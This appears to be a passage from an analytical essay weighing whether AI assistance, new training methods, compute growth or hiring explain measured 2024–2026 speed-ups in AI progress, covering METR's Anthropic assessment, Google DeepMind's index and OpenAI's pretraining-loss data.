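The 2024 acceleration is a useful test because its timing nearly rules out AI as the cause. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, only in February 2025, five months after the first reasoning models came out. Even then, according to Cunningham and colleagues, estimates of AI's effect on engineers' productivity were not clearly above zero, and an influential trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers.

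Companies also kept releasing models without reasoning. Epoch AI finds that these improved by only 6 ECI points a year, compared with 14 for the best models since September 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, and two days later o3, which does. They score 137 and 147 in Epoch AI's data, a gap of more than a year's progress at the old pace of about 8 points a year. AI assistance is a poor explanation for the gap, because OpenAI built both models at about the same time with access to the same AI tools.

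The term "reasoning models" covers several changes. Epoch AI lists three that came within a few months of each other: companies used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and they used more compute for each answer. Running one model with short and long reasoning would isolate the effect of extra compute at run time. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require two models that differ only in how much of it they received, which only the companies can easily make.

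The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates it at 90% on the ECI but 40% on time horizons. The 90% figure relies partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI describes as highly uncertain. An analyst who divides the full 90% among possible causes might therefore be explaining some acceleration that didn't happen.

The 2024 break shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress without much help from AI, so a similar speedup in 2026 is not enough to show that AI caused it. But the timing is no longer a reason to doubt that AI contributed, because models have become better at making research decisions. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

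### Innovations that save more compute in larger runs

Growth accounting can go wrong when innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that they save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs. For example, a new design might reduce the compute requirement by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If a company adopted this design and then only bought more chips each year to train larger models, it would seem to be discovering better algorithms.

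*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested whether this could account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that researchers had calculated for the period up to 2023. The team first experimented on a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They removed or replaced one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most improvements saved less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7, but all the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Adding published estimates for improvements the team did not test brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

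The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A modern Transformer also beat an early one, but that advantage hardly changed with size.

Extrapolated to the amounts of compute used in 2023, the compute saving from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers is a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, which companies adopted in 2022, saves another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold saving from all the innovations combined. Two discoveries may therefore account for much of what looked like a steady flow of them, because their savings grew as companies bought more chips.

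The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains ever larger models of one modern design and invents nothing. Its efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but does not improve when measured against ordinary Transformers.

The same effect can make faster compute growth look like faster algorithmic progress. The 63% figure assumes that compute grows about fourfold a year. If compute growth instead rose from threefold to 5.2-fold a year, as in the worked example, the false gain would rise from about 46% to about 77% a year. That increase would account for about 1.2 of the 3.6 points that the example attributes to faster algorithmic progress.

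These results rest on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because few people have worked out how best to train large ones. The two innovations still account for most of the gain if the measured difference between the scaling curves is 25% too large or too small. The experiments did not test training data or anything introduced after 2023.

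Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that it hardly works on small models because they succeed too rarely, which leaves little to reinforce. If so, growth in compute helped make the 2024 break possible, even if that growth had not sped up at the time. Forethought calls the evidence inconclusive.

Forethought used an earlier version of the LSTM study to estimate how much slower progress would have been without growth in compute. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have improved only 155-fold in runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, lengthening the halving time from about 7 months to about 13. Cunningham and colleagues say this estimate might be too pessimistic. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to grow. If it had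 stopped growing, they would have had more reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

### Davidson's reply

The distortion depends on how much compute grows between one measurement and the next. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that it is small in practice because AI companies probably compare each model with a recent one rather than with a network from 2012. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. With the 2025 algorithms, the second model would have needed 10²⁶ operations, so efficiency appears to have improved 3.3-fold.

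To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match it, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

On a logarithmic scale, the uncorrected gain in this example is still about 30% too large. This error matters for Davidson's question of how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing. It matters less for measuring acceleration, because it mostly cancels if compute grows at the same rate in both periods. It does not cancel if compute starts growing faster, which is when an analyst most needs to separate compute's contribution from AI's. Davidson is also guessing how companies make these measurements and asks them to publish the data.

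### How closely progress tracks compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a much stronger link between compute and time horizons. In its model, time horizons depend on effective compute, and algorithms improve because companies run more experiments. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. Given these assumptions, the growth rate of time horizons must be proportional to that of compute, so if compute starts growing half as fast, time horizons do too.

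The Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families allow a partial check of this, because each contains models of several sizes that share the same methods. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups compared. With methods held fixed, ten times as much compute made time horizons about 2.8 times as long. Most of these horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

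The model can't show that AI contributes little, because it assumes that only compute limits research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and in an appendix they add human researchers to the formula. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because, in their data, OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. A large and growing amount of AI labour could change the result much more.

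The 2024 break is also hard to fit into this model. If the exponential growth rate of time horizons doubled, that of compute should have doubled too, for example from fivefold a year to 25-fold. No published figures show an increase close to that. Reasoning models more likely changed how much companies got out of their compute. A rule estimated under one training method may fail when the method changes. The fact that two trends both rise steadily is also weak evidence that one causes the other.

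### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Growth accounting can always leave something out, so it helps to find cases where AI assistance and its rivals predict different results.

If AI is causing the acceleration, the companies whose researchers rely on it most should have sped up the most relative to their own earlier pace. But only a handful of companies train leading models, and the heaviest users of AI may also be buying the most chips. Companies also benefit from new training methods at different times, as Anthropic and OpenAI may have done with reasoning models. And they copy each other, which spreads the benefits of AI-assisted research to companies that did little of it.

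Within one company, AI should help most with work whose results are quick to check, such as making code run faster. It should help less with new model designs, which may need a large training run to test. If both kinds of work sped up equally, more chips or more staff would be a better explanation than AI. The comparison has to use research tasks rather than benchmarks, because reinforcement learning would also make programming scores rise faster than others. The comparison can still mislead if AI frees engineers from routine coding and they spend the time on model design, which would then speed up even if AI doesn't help with it directly.

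Another test is whether researchers' work speeds up after they get a new model and not before. However, a company rarely changes only one thing in a given month, and people take time to learn new tools. Public capability scores are also too noisy to show a change at a single date.

A company could solve part of this problem by giving a new model to some randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising how much labour and compute each team gets. That would be expensive, so they propose varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, though the answers would be guesses. Even a good experiment would measure what teams produce in a few weeks, which may not translate into better models. Teams without the new model would also still benefit from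 code written by teams that had it.

A period of flat compute would be the clearest test. If a company's chips stopped increasing and its models kept improving faster and faster, compute would be an unlikely cause. The nanoGPT speedrun, which uses fixed hardware, is a small version of this test. No leading company has been through such a period, but OpenAI's projections, as Whitfill and colleagues use them, have its compute growing more slowly from about 2028. In their forecast, this slowdown delays models with a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. If AI were doing much of the research by then, those models should arrive well before 2033. This test would come too late to judge the acceleration of 2026. Its early results would also be hard to interpret, because models released in the first year of a slowdown would still benefit from experiments run before it.

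## Measured acceleration at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026

Separating AI's contribution from other causes requires records that companies rarely show to outsiders. Anthropic showed METR many of its own. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, as well as forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

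Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It could also state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

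Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the case. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. At least the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, who also says that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

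### The benchmark estimate

The main evidence METR could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. dprkay, who redrew METR's chart, puts the recent rate at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
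| AECI, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval accounts for scatter among the models but assumes that METR set up its main analysis correctly. When METR sets up the analysis differently, its estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The result is therefore less certain than the interval alone suggests.

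A year of data is about enough to detect a change of this size. The capability index in the earlier examples has six models a year and a scatter of 3 points. With 19 months of prior data, the time from March 2024 to October 2025, the waiting-time formula gives about ten months to detect a doubling and about five years to detect a 1.3-fold speed-up. If Anthropic had sped up by only 1.3 times, the change would probably not be detectable in the AECI yet.

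The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models has at least two possible explanations, and Bot Mutiny reports both. The first is that the scores for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make the later rise look larger than it was. The error would not have to be large. If the models around October 2025 should have scored 4 points higher, and the scores at both ends of the series were right, the old trend would be about 18 points a year and the new one 25, giving an acceleration factor of 1.4.

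The second explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Rivals' inflated scores would then make Anthropic's recent progress look smaller than it was, and 1.9 would be the better estimate for Anthropic. A simpler reason may be that a company must improve faster than the leading edge of the field to overtake it from behind, so its own trend can double while the field's rises by much less.

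### The judgement of about twofold

METR's overall conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This is close to the AECI estimate, but it is a separate judgement that also draws on the redacted evidence. The conclusion was not unanimous, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes it to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

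The news coverage was less careful than that wording. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a clear test of success, and progress on them may be faster than on the rest of what people want AI to do.

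Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August, its public risk report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

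### Why METR credits AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence. Anthropic redacted the main reasons for the attribution, so outsiders can check only parts of the argument.

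The 80% applies to the acceleration in autumn 2026. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. This fits the usual delay between research and release, since any model released in October 2025 came from research done when Anthropic's staff had much weaker coding agents. AI could still have become the main cause during 2026.

METR says it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and it had seen Anthropic's figures for this compute, broken down by type of training. Training compute may well have been growing quickly throughout, but growth at a steady rate would not explain the acceleration.

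METR's statement covers only training compute. It doesn't address the compute that researchers use for experiments, which is the subject of Tadepalli's argument that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. Part of the disagreement is also about how to assign credit, since Tadepalli credits compute even when AI is the reason a company bought it.

Hiring is another possible cause of the acceleration. METR's assessment quotes eleven Anthropic researchers, and by dprkay's count, two of them mentioned hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other ranked it in the top two. A third researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it. The redactions therefore hide evidence against METR's attribution as well as evidence for it.

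### Whether Anthropic got its reasoning speed-up late

The most serious alternative explanation is nostalgebraist's suggestion that reasoning models sped up Anthropic's progress about a year later than OpenAI's. After the 2024 break, OpenAI's models set most of the ECI records. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025 and then stayed constant, as OpenAI's had.

Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up. Once its own pace had also doubled, it was again the faster of the two, so it caught up and took the lead. Each company's pace has doubled only once. nostalgebraist adds that if reasoning models had doubled the pace and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, which they are not.

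Epoch AI's results make this more plausible. Its separate trends for reasoning models showed a steeper slope as well as a jump, so a change of training method can apparently speed up progress for more than a few months. Such a change would be enough to explain the shape of Anthropic's chart.

Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break, so the objection holds only if Anthropic adopted the method early but scaled it up late. That is possible, but METR is better placed than nostalgebraist to check, because it saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning. METR thought non-AI factors mattered in late 2025, which concedes part of the objection, but its 80% figure implies that it did not think the explanation was sufficient for 2026.

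METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it already contains most of the speed-up from OpenAI's reasoning models. If the 1.4-fold estimate for all developers uses the same dates, the field has sped up a second time, though the second change could be quite small. If the first speed-up began with the release of reasoning models in September 2024, about six months of the baseline belong to the older, slower trend. Using Epoch AI's rates of 8.3 points a year for the older trend and 15.5 for the newer one, the baseline would average 13.2 points a year, and 1.4 times that is only about 1.2 times the newer rate.

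If Anthropic continues to gain 29 points a year, that would be compatible with either a contribution from AI or a single late change of training method, since OpenAI's faster trend also lasted. If AI's contribution is growing as the models improve, the slope should steepen again, which a single change of training method would not explain.

### A jump at Mythos

Mythos Preview scored so well that a jump may account for some of the apparent change in slope. METR's main chart does not include a jump. dprkay refitted the chart in several ways, using Claude Opus 5.5 to make the graphs. For the largest model family of each period, first Opus and then Mythos, a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits well. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use it, the slope is 1.69 times as steep.

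These factors are not directly comparable to METR's 1.9 because they use a different baseline. dprkay compares the slope after Mythos with the slope before it, and the earlier period includes several months after October 2025. If progress had already started to speed up during those months, the total acceleration relative to the old trend is larger than 1.63.

Greater training compute is the obvious explanation for a jump, since Mythos models are larger than Opus models. dprkay points out that METR's statement about compute is ambiguous. METR may mean that compute did not grow faster over the whole period, in which case Mythos could still have used much more than the Opus models released around the same time. Mythos could have been on the long-run trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below it.

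Mowshowitz replies that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change, but Anthropic's unreleased models are not. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the system card of an earlier Claude Haiku model, to 1.9. dprkay agrees that the data are evidence against a jump with no change in slope.

However, the internal models provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent models would. Two of them have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them, which is about three weeks of progress on the new trend. dprkay infers that these two are checkpoints from the same pretraining runs as the public models. If so, they share most of their errors with the public models and add little independent information about the slope.

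Another refit, without Mythos, gives the Opus models a slope of 34.8 points a year, steeper than the Mythos line. That pace cannot last, because Opus would soon overtake the larger models. dprkay suspects that Opus was catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs. If so, a trend through the Opus models would reflect catch-up within Anthropic and be a poor measure of how fast the company's research is moving.

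dprkay's own conclusion is fairly close to METR's. Progress may now be about twice as fast, but only recently, with something like 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. With so few models, that history is hard to tell apart from a steady 1.9.

### High scores and real work

An index built from benchmarks can also rise because companies tune their models to benchmarks. A constant amount of tuning would raise every score without changing the slope, so it matters here only if Anthropic's tuning increased after October 2025. It could have, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers a computer can check, and many benchmarks consist of such tasks. dprkay also suggests that the index might produce straight lines partly because people write new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

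Nostalgebraist also finds the late-2025 break in the ordinary ECI, which is somewhat reassuring because that index comes from Epoch AI, not Anthropic. But it is still based on benchmarks, so it can't show whether the models have improved as much at everyday work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the time horizons predicted from models' ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not be evidence about acceleration, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than the extrapolations from benchmarks implied.

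This is good evidence that the AECI does not measure how useful a model is to a researcher. It is weaker evidence against METR's conclusion, because that conclusion is limited to well-specified tasks and concerns Anthropic, whose data Naam's comparison does not cover.

### What follows if the acceleration compounds

If METR is right about both the pace and the cause, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers a great deal. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, estimates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. If labour and compute for experiments carry equal weight, the uplift to labour must be the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.

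The answer depends heavily on the size of the acceleration. The table assumes that algorithms accounted for half of the previous growth and that labour and compute have equal weight.

| Total pace relative to before | Uplift if AI caused all of the acceleration | Uplift if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| 2.0 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| 3.0 | 25 | 18 |

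None of these paces would surprise METR, and the uplifts they require range from about 2x to 25x. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March would be more than enough for the lower paces but far too little for the highest.

Because ideas get harder to find, the uplift also has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months it may have reached about tenfold, equivalent to giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold from their internal models. This is weak support for Cotra's guess, because Anthropic thought its staff's fourfold estimate in March was somewhat too high, and people generally overestimate how much AI helps them.

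Even a tenfold uplift may be too small to explain a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In the simple model of diminishing returns used earlier, each unit of research adds a fixed amount to efficiency. A tenfold uplift gives 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much research. Over a year, this would raise efficiency about 7.3-fold instead of threefold and make total progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Either ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than this model assumes, or the uplift is larger, or AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

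Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. This is earlier than most outside forecasters have predicted, including the team behind the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*. Todd, as Mowshowitz quotes him, extrapolates from Anthropic's data on automation. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

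The staff's estimates allow a rough check of whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Their estimated uplift rose from fourfold in March to about twelvefold in early November. At 29 points a year, the AECI would have risen about 18 points in that time, so each point increased the uplift by about 6% and, with equal weights on labour and compute, research effort by about 3%. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at about 15% per ECI point, assuming no growth in staff or compute.

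On these figures, AI's help adds to progress but would not keep it accelerating by itself. The figures are poor, because they combine two informal sets of answers and assume that a point on the AECI is worth about as much as a point on the ECI. Anthropic is also still adding staff and chips. But the calculation shows that the extrapolation depends heavily on how much extra research each improvement in the models produces, which nobody has measured well.

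### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress. According to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI was writing most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

The share of Google's code changes that involve a person, 88%, shows how far the company is from full automation, but it does not measure how much faster its staff work. An engineer who gives an agent instructions and checks the result is involved in the change, but may finish it in a tenth of the time. If AI saved time only on the other 12% of changes, and all changes took equally long, work on code would be at most 1.14 times as fast. If AI also shortened the 88% that involve a person, the gain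 could be much larger. The figure does not contradict Anthropic's statement that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, because a person can be involved in a change that AI writes.

Gemini 4 Argon scored above the index's trend, which Google credited to more compute and organisational investment rather than to AI doing research. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the model 53 points on the firm's own index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Much of that gain had already appeared in Google's smaller Flash models. Argon was only 12 points ahead of the latest Flash model, and Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above that class.

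### Whether the two findings conflict

Both companies could be right about themselves, because their researchers may have had AI tools of very different strength. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by March 2026, while Google didn't release Argon to selected users until the end of September. If Google's researchers had nothing comparable before then, AI would have helped them less, and any benefit from Argon would show up mainly in models released in 2027. Two companies are too few to test this explanation properly.

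Google's result is also compatible with a modest speed-up. On an index that normally rises 15 points a year, a 1.3-fold acceleration would add only about 2 points in six months, less than the usual scatter in a single model's score. Google's finding of "no significant acceleration" therefore makes a doubling of its pace over the past year unlikely, assuming its index is about as precise as the ECI, but does not rule out a gain at the lower end of METR's range for Anthropic.

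Some of the contrast may come from how the two analyses treat an unusually good model. Google treats Argon as a point above a steady trend and attributes the excess to extra compute. METR includes Mythos in its estimate of Anthropic's new slope, and it has a reason for the different treatment, since it found no speed-up in the growth of Anthropic's training compute. If METR had treated Mythos as Google treated Argon, its estimate might have been closer to dprkay's, with a jump and a smaller change in slope.

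Both companies have a stake in what they report about themselves, and Google's account has already changed. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in late November, Google's AI chief said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. A fair comparison would use one index for both companies, with the same dates and the same treatment of unusually large models. Epoch AI's public scores would allow most of this, but they leave out the unreleased models that raised Anthropic's estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

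## The 2026 drop in pretraining loss

The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss is much larger than the one in Anthropic's capability index, and outsiders can see the figures behind it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast.

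Few doubt that the newest models predict this code much better than the older ones did, but people disagree about the cause. AI may have sped up OpenAI's research, or OpenAI may have struggled with pretraining for two years and then caught up.

### Why researchers watch loss

A benchmark stops being useful once models answer nearly every question correctly. Loss can keep falling for much longer, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. According to Kaplan, companies can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

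Pachocki has a more fundamental reason for tracking loss, which is that he thinks most AI methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, because it only has to store what it failed to predict. Each token takes up about 1.31 bits at a loss of 0.91, which GPT-4 reached, and about 1.10 bits at 0.76, so the same code fits into a file 16% smaller.

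However, loss does not measure the capability a model gains after pretraining. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. According to Kaplan, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the scores of Anthropic's models on the ECI and other measures but hardly changed their loss, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

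### Seven times what?

The factor of seven is less certain than the drop itself. Techkoll reports that METR gets a factor between four and ten, depending on how it fits the trend. The range is wide mainly because the factor is calculated by dividing by the old slope, which was so close to zero that small changes in it change the result a lot.

METR's line falls by only about 0.08 over the whole period before the break. Loss fell by that much between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, from 0.99 to 0.91, then barely changed for nearly three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's chart. If an analyst started the baseline at GPT-4 and found an earlier slope of 0.005 a year, the recent decline would be 31 times as steep as the baseline, with no change in the recent data.

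Comparing the recent pace with the average over the whole period gives a much smaller factor. OpenAI links its striking results in mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If that model dates from about October 2026, loss has fallen by an average of 0.042 a year since GPT-4, and the recent pace is 3.7 times that.

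The timing of the improvement also depends on which models are included. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. An analyst who kept only record-setting models, as most analysts do with capability scores, would therefore place some of the improvement a year before METR's break.

The recent slope matters more for forecasts than the ratio does. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months at the new pace, compared with about three years at the old one.

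### Why loss should fall more and more slowly

Under a standard scaling law, a model's loss is the sum of a floor that no model can get below and a remainder that shrinks as effective compute grows. Each tenfold increase in effective compute removes the same percentage of the remainder, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Suppose the loss floor is 0.40, a model starts at 0.90, and every tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30% of the remaining gap. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, loss falls from 0.90 to 0.75, 0.65 and then 0.57. The yearly drops shrink from 0.15 to 0.11 to 0.07, even though effective compute grows at the same rate each year.

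A company whose effective compute grows at a steady rate should therefore see its loss curve flatten, but OpenAI's became steeper. Either its effective compute began to grow much faster or something changed that the scaling law does not cover. How much faster it would have to grow depends on the floor, which nobody knows. The table shows the required growth under four sets of assumptions, all starting from a loss of 0.90.

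| Floor | Remainder removed by ten times the compute | Yearly growth at the old pace | Yearly growth at the new pace | Total growth to reach 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 30% | 1.2-fold | 5-fold | 4-fold |
| 0.40 | 30% | 1.3-fold | 11-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.60 | 30% | 1.6-fold | 110-fold | 58-fold |
| 0.40 | 15% | 1.9-fold | 200-fold | 105-fold |

In every row, the old pace implies that effective compute less than doubled each year, which is very slow for an industry where training compute alone has grown four- to fivefold a year. The new pace is typical in the first two rows but extraordinarily fast in the last two. The slow pace before 2026 therefore needs explaining at least as much as the faster pace since.

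### Two years of research at once

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers such an explanation on the forum LessWrong. gw says it is basically common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then came a model with the code name Spud, in about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time.

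On this account, OpenAI first solved its pretraining problems and then applied everything its researchers had worked out in the meantime. It also had far more chips than its recent pretraining runs had used, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs. The timing fits, since gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. Some of the runs may have overlapped.

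The backlog could easily have been large enough to explain the whole fall from 0.90 to 0.76. If OpenAI's training compute could have grown 4.5-fold a year and its methods improved threefold a year, two unused years of growth amount to about 180 times as much effective compute, which is more than the fall requires in any row of the table. These are typical industry growth rates, though, and OpenAI's own could have been much lower.

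GPT-4.5 also supports this account. OpenAI trained it before its researchers had useful coding agents, yet it had a much lower loss than other models from around the same time, mainly because it was larger.

gw doesn't claim that the explanation is definitely true. gw calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its report. That seems fair. Catching up after a pause requires no new cause, and public statements from before the release of the data already pointed to it. But the account rests on one executive's remark and on industry gossip about failed training runs, and neither gives any amounts of compute.

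Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that if companies agreed to slow AI down by not training models below a certain loss, they would keep discovering better methods without using them. A company that later broke the agreement could then catch up very quickly. If gw is right, OpenAI's chart already shows an accidental example of this.

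### What AI could have contributed

AI-assisted research can't easily explain why the break came in February. dprkay guesses better methods take three to six months to show up in pretraining. The methods behind a February model would then date from autumn 2025 or earlier, when coding agents were weaker. METR thinks that even at Anthropic, factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

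AI may have helped more with the later models. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that heavy users among its researchers doubled their spending on AI between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 a day each. With a delay of three to six months, most of the benefit would reach pretraining between November 2026 and February 2027, so little of it can have affected the losses OpenAI published in November.

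Pachocki's own forecast also suggests that AI did not cause most of the 2026 drop. According to overfeed.news's summary of the post, OpenAI could conceivably see an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, similar to the one in mathematics. If Pachocki believed that AI had already caused most of the drop, he would probably not have placed the avalanche in the following year, though he could have meant a second and larger one.

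The two accounts can also both be partly true. AI tools may have helped engineers find out why earlier runs had failed, or apply two years of ideas in a few months instead of a year. In that case AI would have made the catch-up faster, but the ideas would still have come from people. AI would then have contributed more to the speed of the drop than to its size.

### Problems with the measuring stick

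Some of the bend could come from the way OpenAI measures loss. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the chart is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. With a small sample, a model can lower its loss a lot by learning a few habits that happen to be common in that sample, such as the way OpenAI's engineers name things.

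A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the trend. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a piece of code into 100 tokens with a total loss of 91, or 0.91 per token. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 95 longer tokens and the model predicts it exactly as well, the loss is 0.96 per token. The model would look worse by 0.05, which is more than two years of progress on the old trend. An uncorrected switch could therefore have hidden real progress after GPT-4, making the flat stretch look flatter than it should. The switch can't explain the 2026 drop, because it happened two years earlier. Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

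Training data is harder to rule out. OpenAI's sample consists of code, and companies now train their models on more code than they used to. A model trained on more code will predict code better even if it hasn't improved at anything else. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from decisions about training data, such as how much code to include.

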